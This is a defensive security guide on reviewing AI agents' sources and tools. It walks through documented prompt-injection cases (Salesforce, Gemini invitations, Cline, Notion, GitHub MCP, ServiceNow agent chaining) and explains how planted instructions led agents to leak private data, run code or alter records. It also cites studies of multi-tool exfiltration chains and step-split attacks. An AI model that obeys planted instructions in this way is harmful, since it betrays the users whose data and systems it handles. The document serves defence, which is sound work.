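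Salesforce defended against this with a list of domains from which images could load. One domain on the list had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. They say that no data could have left without that domain. The sale gave a permitted destination a new owner but did not change the list, or who could write to the form, which was public by design. The list also allowed whole domains of hosting companies whose customers can publish there, so a domain's owner may not be the only one who can receive data through it.

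Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents, on 8 September according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Noma describes only its own test of the method. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* opens by saying only that the method "could have been used", although its title suggests a crime.

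### The Gemini invitation

Google's assistant Gemini can answer questions about a user's calendar. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported that an outsider could exploit this by sending the user an invitation with an instruction in its description. According to The Hacker News, the instruction took effect only when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then read the planted text, created a new event containing a summary of the user's private meetings, and gave the user a harmless answer. In many companies' configurations, the attacker could see the new event.

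The calendar was therefore both a source that outsiders could write to and a tool that could send data to them. A reviewer could easily miss the second role, because creating an event looks like a change to the user's own records. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

Strangers could write to calendars long before Gemini read them. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) introduced an option to keep unknown senders' invitations off the calendar until the user accepts them, which shows that such invitations were already arriving. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) described the same route into Gemini months before Miggo's report, and argued that an attacker needs only to send an invitation or email with a simple instruction in the subject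 line.

A setting can still widen this group of writers. Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* lists three defaults that an administrator can choose: invitations from everyone, from known senders, or only those the user has responded to. Changing the default from known senders to everyone lets any stranger who knows an employee's address add events to that employee's calendar. Even "known senders" includes anyone the user has interacted with, so an outsider may qualify after a short exchange of emails. Users can also override the default, although administrators have been able to limit users' choices since 14 August 2026, according to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding*, a summary of a Google notice.

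### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding tool with a public issue tracker on GitHub. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an automated job in which Claude, Anthropic's model, read each new issue and could run commands. Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue. In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Saoud Rizwan (2026) describes this as equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands where the job ran.

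In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan explains that an instruction in an issue's title could make the model run an attacker's code. The job running the model had few permissions, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could put altered files in the cache, wait for the release job to load them and steal the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan tested only the first stage, in his own copy of the repository, and the model ran his code every time.

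Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and received no answer. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February somebody used the remaining credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program that the users had not asked for. Cline replaced that version about eight hours later. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at Endor Labs who rated the impact low, but an intruder with the same credential could have published malware.

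The intruder probably came in through the issue tracker, but the evidence is incomplete. Rizwan's explanation starts with the tracker, while Khan calls it the most obvious path but says the first step is unclear. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a newsletter post, states this more confidently and cites test issues that a suspected attacker opened on 31 January. Khan independently found that suspicious failures in Cline's release job began the same day, which makes the tracker considerably more likely.

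The same people could write to the tracker as before. Cline made the decisive change in a file in its own repository, so a code review could have caught it. But GitHub also made a change outside Cline's code. In November 2025 it altered how it clears full caches, which Khan says made this kind of attack much easier. A reviewer who assumed the cache still worked the old way would have underestimated the danger.

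| Case | Who could write | Had the writers changed? | What was new | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Any visitor to the form | No | An agent read the leads, and a trusted domain had a new owner | Researchers' demonstration |
| Gemini invitation | Anyone who could send an invitation | No | An assistant read the events and could create more | Researchers' demonstration |
| Cline | Any GitHub user | No | A model read new issues and could run commands | Unauthorised release |

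These cases are direct evidence for reviewing any source that outsiders can write to before a model reads it. They are also relevant to a source that opens to outsiders after the model is connected, because the attack works the same way in either order. The order still matters to the operator, because deciding to connect a model to a public form can prompt a review, and no such decision arises when a source opens after the connection.

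### When a domain changes hands

In ForcedLeak, data could leave the system through an expired domain. An expired domain can also bring untrusted content into a system, because its new owner controls what every old address on it returns.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) studies how control of a source can change in image datasets used to train AI models. Publishers often distribute these datasets as lists of web addresses and captions instead of images. Anyone who trains a model on the dataset downloads the images later, sometimes years after the publishers looked at them. If a domain has expired in the meantime, whoever buys it can supply different images. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the publishers and the later users see different content at the same address.

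"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images at less than a fifth of a cent each. The researchers bought some expired domains, but only to count how many people were still downloading from them, and they served no planted images.

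The 0.01% figure does not apply to an assistant that reads web pages while it works. An attacker who wants to influence training needs some share of a huge collection, but a single page may be enough if the assistant retrieves it for the right question. The low price still applies, because the attacker is buying the same thing.

One defence is to publish a hash of each image, so that later users can reject any file that has changed. Comparing hashes also flags harmless changes, such as resizing, and is little help with pages that are meant to change, such as a courier's price list. For those pages, an operator can record who owns the domain and when its registration expires, and check both at each review.

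A domain's expiry matters only if the threat model relies on who owns the domain. The shop's register already lists the writers of web pages as "anyone who can publish on the web", which includes anyone who buys an old domain. If the shop limited web fetching to its courier's site, the entry would name the courier, and would become false if the courier's domain registration lapsed.

### How common planted instructions are on the web

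Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion web pages. A program first selected pages containing typical phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The later stages were needed because most of the early matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

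Most of the genuine instructions were pranks meant to change an assistant's tone, requests to add useful context to a summary, promotions for a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several instructions to delete the user's files. It considered these unsophisticated, and saw little use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

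Google also compared snapshots over time and found 32% more detections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no absolute numbers, and a rise from 25 pages to 33 would also be 32%. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for snapshot size, which varies. The figure supports Google's view that interest is growing, but an operator can't use it to estimate how likely a system is to encounter a hostile page.

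The security company Forcepoint also looked for planted instructions on the web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google mostly saw individuals experimenting, while Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. The two findings are compatible, because Google also found promotional instructions that an automated marketing program had apparently written. Shared tools may so far be more common in advertising than in theft.

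Google's method would miss unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and it contains no private mailboxes, calendars or company wikis. A low rate of planted text on the open web is weak evidence about a source with few writers, where an attacker chooses the target and may plant only one passage, which was all Noma and Miggo each needed.

### Reviewing the wider group

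A reviewer compares the old and new writers, checks what they have written, lowers the source's trust level and limits the tools their text can influence. If the change is already live, limiting the tools first makes sense because reading old pages can take days.

The reviewer first compares the writers listed in the register with the live permissions, including the members of every group. Exports can speed this up. According to thenote.app's *Google Workspace Weekly Recap*, Google has added external-sharing fields to its inventory report for Drive, its file-storage service. The reviewer should also try to write to the source from an account like the new writers' and from one that should have no access, because a settings page can be wrong. Cline's management page for npm, for example, listed no active credentials while the stolen one still worked. The reviewer also needs the date the permission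 changed, which may be months before anyone noticed.

That date determines which content to check. If the source keeps a version history, the reviewer can read everything that changed after that date. If outsiders could write to the source before the model began reading it, the check has to go back further, so Noma advised Salesforce's customers to audit all their existing leads. Closing a source to outsiders again doesn't remove what they already wrote. When an administrator sets Google Calendar to stop adding strangers' invitations, the new default applies only to future invitations, and existing events stay on the calendar. A repository that has become public also needs a check for secrets, since outsiders can now read its old text. They can also imitate its wording, which may help a planted passage rank well in a search.

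Lowering the trust level means updating the register and the labels on the stored passages to show the least trusted person who can now write to the source. Pages that only employees have edited can keep their old label if outsiders cannot edit them. Once an outsider has edited a page, the lower label should stay until somebody reads the whole page, because an employee who later corrects a spelling mistake has not vouched for the rest.

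A short field can still hold a malicious instruction. Noma's researchers rejected fields of up to 80 characters for their attack, but Khan's instruction fitted into an issue title, and *Invitation Is All You Need!* describes instructions in subject lines. A length limit makes an attack harder to write, but the reviewer should still count whoever fills in the field as a writer.

The tools that need limits are those the new writers could use to do harm. In August 2025, as a precaution against prompt injection, Salesforce began requiring a person's confirmation more often for its standard agent actions. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list cancelling an order and resetting a password among these actions, and recommend that customers also require confirmation for sensitive actions they have built themselves. Cline went further and removed its triage job. It says any replacement will be read-only,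 with no access to commands.

### The shop's handbook

When the head of support asks to give the contractors editing rights, the assistant already has two outward tools. The request therefore goes into Hold, and the contractors get no access until the review is finished.

The security lead prefers nine named accounts to a group, but the contractors' company changes its staff often and wants to manage the group itself. The shop agrees, provided the head of support counts the group's members every week.

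The contractors need to update only the delivery pages, so the head of support prepares editing rights for those pages. The security lead tests the rights with one contractor's account before the others get access. The contractor can't edit the refunds page but can comment on it, and the developers discover that the index includes comments. They remove comments from the index because the assistant doesn't need them.

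Next the developers ask the assistant 20 common questions and check which passages the search returns. A question about a refund for a late parcel brings up one of the delivery pages. The contractors' text can therefore affect answers on other topics, even though their editing rights limit which pages they can change. A separate index, like the one for the mailbox, would be awkward because staff ask about deliveries all day, often in the same sentence as refunds.

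The developers instead label every passage from the delivery pages "contractors can edit". When the search returns one of these passages, the application shows the label beside the answer, and the employee checks any refund rule against the refunds page. Because the application adds the label, a planted instruction can't make the model omit it. The application also disables email sending and web fetching for the rest of that conversation, because the passage stays in the context for later questions. Staff can still check a draft and send it themselves.

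The day before the contractors start, the head of support saves a copy of the delivery pages. Each quarter, she compares the current pages with that copy to see everything that has changed. If the contract ends, removing the group will stop new edits, but the contractors' text will keep its label until an employee has read it.

The security lead approves the change and writes "S = 3 to 4, T = 2, paths 6 to 8, Hold" in the note, along with these conditions. The note still counts eight paths because a later change could remove the block on the two tools. If the contractors' company brings in a subcontractor's staff, the shop has a new, less trusted kind of writer, and the handbook needs another review.

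## Reviewing a new tool

The contractors' editing rights went into Hold because the assistant could already send email and fetch web pages. A new tool can also create attack paths by combining with sources that reviewers approved when the assistant could do less. Testing the tool alone would not reveal these paths.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The best-known test for a dangerous combination comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has three things at once:

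- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The S × T count uses the same three conditions as the trifecta. The trifecta gives a quick yes or no, which may be enough to reject a tool. If the answer is yes and the operator still wants the tool, the count shows how many pairs need checking.

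Willison calls the possible ways for data to leave a system "almost limitless". Suppliers have usually fixed published attacks by closing the route the attacker used. But an operator who connects one company's mailbox to another company's web tool creates a combination that neither supplier controls.

Like S × T, the trifecta misses damage that needs no data to leave. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October 2025, covers more of this damage. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

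- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or an order. If a task needs all three properties, the agent's actions need a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant.

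| Properties kept | How the email assistant gives up the third | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| A and C | It has no access to private data or sensitive systems | It sends spam or alters whatever it can reach |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the message | It gives the user false information |

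An agent can also switch from one pair to another. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to private data, then permanently disables outside communication before it opens internal systems. Any planted text is still in the context and may distort the answer, but the agent can no longer send the private data out.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't deal with false information in answers, an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. But the diagram published with the rule labels any two of the properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). The attack on Cline's issue tracker shows why that label is too strong. A reviewer might have decided that Cline's job had properties A and C but not B, because the job had few permissions of its own, and so missed the route through the shared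 cache. To apply the rule properly, a reviewer has to include systems that the agent can reach indirectly.

### Five questions about a tool

1. What can the tool do, including unintended effects such as carrying data out in a web address?
2. Who could have written the text it returns? If outsiders could, the tool is also an outsider-written source.
3. What can it do in combination with each source, each other tool and its own results?
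4. Whose credentials does it use, and what else can that account reach?
5. Should the operator refuse the tool, narrow it, require approval for each use or accept it?

Three published demonstrations show how a reviewer could answer the first four questions incorrectly. In each, the tools worked as their supplier designed them.

### Notion's web search

Notion is an online workspace where companies keep documents and databases. In September 2025 it released version 3.0, with agents that could search the web as well as the workspace. A day later, Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, described a demonstration by Abi Raghuram. A PDF contained instructions, in white text on a white background, for the agent to read a list of clients and put their names and revenue into a web address. The agent then passed that address to the search tool, which would send the data to the attacker's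 server.

The attack needed no function for sending email or uploading files, so a reviewer who looked only for those would have missed it.

The Decoder reports that CodeIntegrity, the security company behind the demonstration, considers conventional access controls inadequate here. Role-based controls would not help if the user is allowed to read the client list. The Decoder also reports that the company sees connections to GitHub, Gmail and Jira as further routes for attack. CodeIntegrity uses "lethal trifecta" for a different combination (agents, tools and long-term memory), so reviewers who see the phrase should check which meaning applies.

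Notion treats prompt injection as an industry-wide problem and says no system offers perfect protection. Its help page describes better detection of hidden commands, user approval for suspicious links, and settings that let administrators restrict web addresses or turn off web search. Notion takes responsibility for the safety of its agents but makes customers responsible for their settings on external content. Customers therefore have to decide whether an agent that reads confidential pages should search the web.

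Notion also advises customers to require confirmation for tools that are not read-only. That advice would not cover web search if the customer classed it as read-only, so the separate web settings matter more for that tool.

Refusing every such combination would rule out much of what people want from agents. Schneier (2025) writes in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* that the trifecta's abilities are "basically the point of AI agents". An operator who accepts this still has to choose which agents get all three abilities.

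### The GitHub MCP server

GitHub's MCP server lets an assistant read and change code repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers opened an issue containing an instruction in the public repository, which anyone could have done. When the user asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues, the model read the instruction and then the private repositories. It published what it found, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, in a pull request on the public repository.

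Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies all three parts of the trifecta in this one server. An assistant with no other connections would gain a data-theft path as soon as it was connected to the server, because the server supplies both the outsider's text and a way to send data out. A reviewer who checked the server only in combination with tools that were already connected would miss this path. This is why the third question includes a tool's own results.

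The GitHub MCP server works through the user's account, so the agent could read whatever the user could, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. That included private repositories the user had not asked it to open. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. A reviewer should therefore compare what the account can reach with what the task needs.

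Invariant Labs doesn't consider this a flaw in the server's code and argues that GitHub alone can't fix it with a patch. It recommends limiting the agent to one repository per session and sells software that can enforce the limit. The limit would have stopped this attack because the agent had to read one repository and write to another. It would not protect a secret stored in the same repository as the planted issue.

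In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Arora reports finding no response from GitHub and says that someone's later reproduction of the problem went unanswered. This is weak evidence of GitHub's view, because the company may have replied somewhere Arora didn't look. Arora also points out that a list of approved tool names would have allowed the whole attack, since the user had approved every tool involved.

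Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers said that careful checking would prevent the attack, but they suspect that many users choose "always allow". Someone who approves dozens of harmless calls a day has an obvious reason to choose that option.

### ServiceNow's agents

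ServiceNow's software runs help desks and other office services, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. AppOmni, a security company, describes how its researcher Aaron Costello exploited this feature. It was available because, by default, the standard models supported it, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each published agent was visible to the rest of its team.

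Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One summarised and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then used an account that could open tickets but not read other people's to put an instruction in a ticket's description. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it brought in the second. Together they copied the text of a restricted ticket into Costello's own, where the low-privileged account could read it.

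ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. The agents could open the restricted ticket because, by default, they have the rights of whoever starts the conversation. In AppOmni's account, the person who wrote the ticket had low privileges, whereas TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* attributes the attack to "malicious low-privileged agents". In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out.

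ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed, but told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it was not a bug. He recommends having people supervise any tool that changes records or sends email, and putting agents with different duties in separate teams. AppOmni sells software that monitors these agents, so it benefits from customers' concern, but its main recommendations use ServiceNow's own settings. ServiceNow is right that an administrator can prevent the attack, but documentation is a weak safeguard when agents join a team automatically and, as AppOmni reports, users often don't realise it. The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

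Publishing one agent can give another agent new tools without anyone opening the second agent's settings. An operator whose agents can gain tools this way should review a new agent's tools in combination with every source that any agent on the team reads.

The case also shows a gap in S × T. If only employees could open tickets, S would be zero, but one employee could still steal records meant for another. An organisation with confidential internal records should repeat the count for each sensitive group of records. S is then the number of sources that people without access to those records can write to, and T is the number of tools that could pass the records to those people.

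### Experiments on combinations

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often public MCP servers offer the parts of such an attack: the ability to bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. A language model selected candidates from the descriptions of 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers, people checked the selection, and the researchers then ran the candidates. They confirmed at least one of these abilities in 1,062 tools on 370 servers. The true number may be higher, because about 30% of the servers needed access credentials that the researchers could not readily get.

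Of the 1,360 servers, 128 could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. Only two could do all three, so a reviewer who checked each server alone for all three abilities would have cleared the other 1,358. But choosing one server for each role gives 128 × 155 × 96, or about 1.9 million combinations, although few people would install most of these combinations.

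Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains of three tools, nine of which used tools from different servers. They planted an instruction where the first tool would read it and tried each chain ten times in Cursor, a coding program, with approvals switched off. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined web pages, work plans and the names of music collections. The researchers think attacks succeed more often when the tools have related functions.

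The attack's success depended heavily on the model. In a further test of one chain, all 75 attempts against GPT-5 and all 75 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed, while most attempts against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded. However, the test used only three fixed wordings and didn't adapt them to each model, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were immune.

A combination of skills can also cause harm when nobody has planted an instruction. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with pairs of skills. One skill found a target, such as a permission setting or a device, and the other could act on it. The user's request sounded like an ordinary task and did not tell the agent to combine the skills harmfully. A trial counted as harmful only if the second skill changed the target that the first had found.

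| Skills available | Average harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| Finding only | 0% |
| Acting only | 1.4% |
| Both | 33.6% |

These averages cover nine models, with 150 cases and five trials of each. With both skills, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. It was 4.4% for GPT-5.4 but 48.1% for GPT-5.5, so a supplier's newer model may be riskier with the same tools.

In a second test, Xie and colleagues added a skill that reviewed the security of other skills. After it endorsed a harmful skill, agents installed that skill in 83.9% of trials on average, compared with 1.1% without the endorsement. A tool that only gives advice can therefore make another tool more dangerous. The researchers used simulated environments, and a real system's permissions might have blocked some of these actions.

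In the *STAC* experiments (Li, He et al., 2025), the attacker is the user, who divides a harmful goal into steps that look harmless. For example, the user asks an agent to compress an important document, then delete the original to avoid duplicates, and finally clear out old compressed files. The third step destroys the only copy, and no data leaves the system.

Across 483 cases and eight models, the attacks succeeded an average of 91.2% of the time within three attempts at the last step. Most real attacks would probably succeed less often, because the attacker in these tests knew all the tools and available data, and the researchers wrote the earlier steps into the conversation as if the agent had already carried them out. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged the results. With real MCP servers, where the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions, the success rate fell to 35.5% on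 32 tasks, compared with 12.5% for attacks without a prepared chain.

Li and colleagues also tried instructions that told the agent to weigh harms and benefits before each action. For GPT-4.1, these instructions cut the success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but it was back to 86.7% by the third. The researchers left tests of planted text for future work. Their results suggest that a reviewer shouldn't rely on the model to detect a dangerous sequence, even when the operator has told it to look for one.

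A strict rule against risky combinations would be safer but could make an agent much less useful. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) presents 16 security policies for a catalogue of 32 tools and calculates which policies can be combined. The default rule blocked 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of groups of three, while a looser version blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures describe the researchers' own policies and don't measure attacks, but they show that a strict rule can exclude many ordinary combinations.

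Their paper also explains why checking pairs of tools isn't always enough. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed flaws needed more than one tool. After checking a new tool in pairs with the existing ones, a reviewer should therefore also follow tasks from beginning to end.

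### Refuse, narrow, require approval or accept

| Decision | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A Notion administrator turns off web search | Staff may turn to a tool that nobody has reviewed |
| Narrow | An agent may open only one GitHub repository per session | Planted text and private data may both be inside the limit |
| Require approval | A person checks each change that a ServiceNow agent makes | People may approve without reading |
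| Accept | An agent gains a calculator that runs locally and stores nothing | A later update may change what the tool does |

Narrowing what a tool can do is often the best choice because it works even when nobody is paying attention. The application can limit the addresses, records or recipients the tool can use. For its hypothetical travel assistant, Meta suggests refusing web addresses that the agent constructed itself, which would have blocked the Notion attack.

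Approval works better when a person can see the harm in what they approve. A support employee can recognise another customer's address in a draft but may miss it in a long string of characters. Approval is also more reliable when requests are rare, so a reviewer should estimate how many each employee will see in a day.

### Web fetching at the shop

The shop reviews web fetching after the mailbox connector gains its sending function and before the contractors arrive. Staff want the assistant to check couriers' tracking pages and look up manufacturers' instructions. At this point S is 2, T is 1, and there are two data-theft paths.

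To list the tool's effects, the developers set up a test server and ask the assistant to fetch a page whose address includes an invented customer's name. The name appears in the server's log, which confirms that a request can carry data out. The tool has no credentials, but because it runs inside the shop's network, it can open an internal administration page that outsiders can't reach. When the developers discover this, they restrict the tool to public addresses.

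The developers then pair each outsider-written source, now including web pages, with each outward tool.

| Source of a planted instruction | Data leaves by email | Data leaves by web request |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery notes | Existing path | New path |
| Support mailbox | Existing path | New path |
| Web pages | New path | New path |

In the bottom-right path, an attacker puts instructions on a web page for the assistant to look up an order and then fetch a second URL containing the customer's details. The attacker needs no other source or outward tool. The handbook isn't in the table because only employees can edit it at this stage.

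The developers also review the new tool in combination with the drafting tool. A false refund rule on a web page could end up in a draft. The table omits this risk because it covers only thefts. Staff already check drafts, and the security lead asks them to compare any refund advice with the handbook.

The shop considers refusing the tool, since staff can open web pages themselves, but they check dozens of parcels a day. A list of permitted sites would cover the couriers but not the manufacturers, which change with the shop's stock. The shop also can't forbid the assistant from constructing addresses, because a courier's tracking address must include the parcel number.

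The security lead decides that the employee must approve each page's full address before the application requests the page. An employee may not notice customer data disguised as a parcel number, so the register still lists the tool as outward. Approving addresses also doesn't stop a planted page from triggering an email, so the application disables email sending for the rest of any conversation in which it has fetched a page.

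The change note reads "S = 2 to 3, T = 1 to 2, paths 2 to 6, Hold" and lists both conditions. The developers also log every address the assistant requests, so that after three months the shop can see whether a short list of sites would meet most of its needs.

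## Detecting changes that suppliers make to approved tools

The shop's developers wrote the web-fetching tool, so it will stay as they tested it until one of them edits it. The support mailbox works through a connector that another company runs. That company can add a tool, rewrite a tool's description or change what a tool does without asking the shop, which is how the connector gained its sending function.

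### How often connectors change

From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors that were already live in the Claude and ChatGPT directories, and 931 of them (37%) changed (*Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*).

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed which inputs they accept | 664 |
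| Connectors that began giving the model general instructions | 283 |
| New permissions requested | 86 |
| Connectors that moved to a different server address | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for writing | 21 |
| Tools relabelled from read-only to writing | 12 |
| Connectors that gained a new way to display results | 8 |

PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if these numbers alarm people. Its headline figure of one change every nine minutes is the least useful of them. That rate implies about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the itemised changes add up to only about 3,900, or one every 15 minutes, and PromptArmor doesn't explain the difference. The interval also depends on how many connectors the company watched. Even at the headline rate, the average connector changed about once every 16 days, and 63% of connectors didn't change at all.

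Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write rose from 3 to 10, and the number labeled "destructive" rose from 0 to 4. The connector for Miro, an online whiteboard, went from 1 tool that could write to 15.

Suppliers may make such changes openly. *Dropbox expands AI integrations with ChatGPT & Claude* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported Dropbox's expanded integrations as product news on 14 July, including functions for organising files and creating shareable links. PromptArmor had already recorded the 24 tools in a study that ended before then. A company that relied on product news could have learned about the tools after its employees' assistants had them.

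Some of the increases may reflect fuller disclosure instead of new powers. OAuth is a common standard for letting one application act in another on a user's behalf, and each permission granted this way is called a scope. In the study, Dropbox's connector went from 0 listed scopes to 8, and Slack's went from 1 to 34. But Dropbox's connector already had three tools that could write, and it could hardly have written to private files without any permission, so the directory probably didn't list its scopes at first. Slack's connector also gained tools for creating channels and deleting messages, so some of its 33 additional scopes may reflect new powers.

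Slack, Dropbox and the payments company Brex, which added 16, seem to account for 57 of the 86 new permissions, so the total depends heavily on how the directory recorded those three tools. An administrator can settle the question for one company by comparing the permissions that a new connection to Slack or Dropbox requests with those that the service recorded when employees first connected.

The 12 relabelled tools raise the same doubt, because someone may have corrected a label without changing the tool. The number of connectors with general instructions rose from zero to 283 after ChatGPT added a field for them. These instructions still matter because they go straight into the model's context. For example, the instructions for a connector called Aleph direct the model to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor warns that this feedback could include sensitive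 data the user was working with. A reviewer who read only the tool's name might not realise that it sends data out.

The same brand can also have different connectors in different assistants. PromptArmor's listing for Claude's Dropbox connector shows 19 tools and gives the date added as 15 June 2026, midway through the study. A register entry with only the name "Dropbox" therefore doesn't identify what somebody approved.

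### The workload for a company with 20 connectors

A company with 20 average connectors would have seen about seven of them change during the study. The number of individual changes it would have seen depends on which of PromptArmor's totals is right, and even more on which connectors it uses.

| Basis for the estimate | Changes in six weeks | Changes per week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 average connectors, itemised total | 31 | 5 |
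| 20 average connectors, headline rate | 53 | 9 |
| Datadog, Slack, GitHub and Dropbox alone | 616 | 103 |

If each change took ten minutes to assess, the average company would need an hour or an hour and a half a week. The four popular services in the last row would take 17 hours. That row overstates the work for a company with only one assistant, because PromptArmor combines the ChatGPT and Claude versions. Many changes also arrive together. The security company Zscaler added 122 tools on one day, and a reviewer could decide once to leave them all off.

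Very few changes give a read-only connector the ability to write. At the study's rate, a company with 20 average connectors would see this happen about once every 36 weeks. But new tools would arrive about twice a week, and someone would have to review them to catch that change.

### Compatible updates that widen a tool's powers

Software suppliers commonly judge an update by whether existing uses still work. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) explains why this is a poor test for an AI agent's tools. An MCP server publishes an input schema for each tool, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts. The Desktop Commander server has a tool that runs commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, this tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted "shell", the name of the program that interprets the command.

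The update was backward-compatible because every earlier call still worked. But the model could now choose a different shell. If an operator had permitted certain commands after checking what they did in one shell, the same text might do something else in another. The list of permitted commands would then no longer limit what could run, even though it hadn't changed.

Two conditions express the difference. Let Old be the set of inputs that the old schema accepts and New the set that the new schema accepts:

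compatible: Old ⊆ New

no wider authority: New ⊆ Old, for inputs that carry authority

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. An input carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how it runs. A page number in a list of search results carries no authority. The two conditions apply ⊆ in opposite directions, so an update that adds an optional "shell" input meets the first condition but fails the second.

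An input that the model leaves out also has an effect. If a tool used to require the name of a project and an update makes it optional, the server may now choose the project itself. SchemaCaps therefore compares the values that would take effect, including defaults, and works in this order:

1. If the server's identity has changed, or the tool has lost its read-only label or gained a warning label, suspend the tool and ask for approval.
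2. If the input schema is the same, continue without asking, even if the description is different.
3. If some inputs restrict others in a way the program can't compare reliably, suspend the tool and ask.
4. Compare the inputs one by one. Suspend the tool if it accepts an input it used to reject, allows a wider range of values, has a different default or makes a required input optional.
5. Otherwise, accept the new schema without asking.

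By default, the program treats every input as carrying authority, because a supplier could give a dangerous input an innocent name. The operator can list harmless inputs. When the program suspends a tool, the operator can approve the new version, limit the values it accepts or refuse it.

Ameur and colleagues tested the rule on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026. They found 1,197 cases where an existing tool's input schema changed between successive releases. Of these changes, 580 were backward-compatible, and 412 of those (71%) widened at least one input. The researchers judged that at least 76 of them added or widened an input that carried authority.

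They then counted how often four rules would require someone to reapprove an existing tool. Two of the rules use pinning, which means storing a tool's approved definition and flagging any later version that differs.

| Rule | Requests for approval | What gets through without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Nothing that appears in the definition |
| Pin only the input schema | 1,197 | Rewritten descriptions |
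| SchemaCaps | 645 | Rewritten descriptions and narrower inputs |
| Check compatibility | 617 | All compatible updates, including the 412 that widen an input |

SchemaCaps and the compatibility check generate similar numbers of requests, but often for different updates. The compatibility check generates requests only for updates that would break existing calls. None of its 617 requests concern the 412 updates, because those updates would not break existing calls, but SchemaCaps generates requests for all 412.

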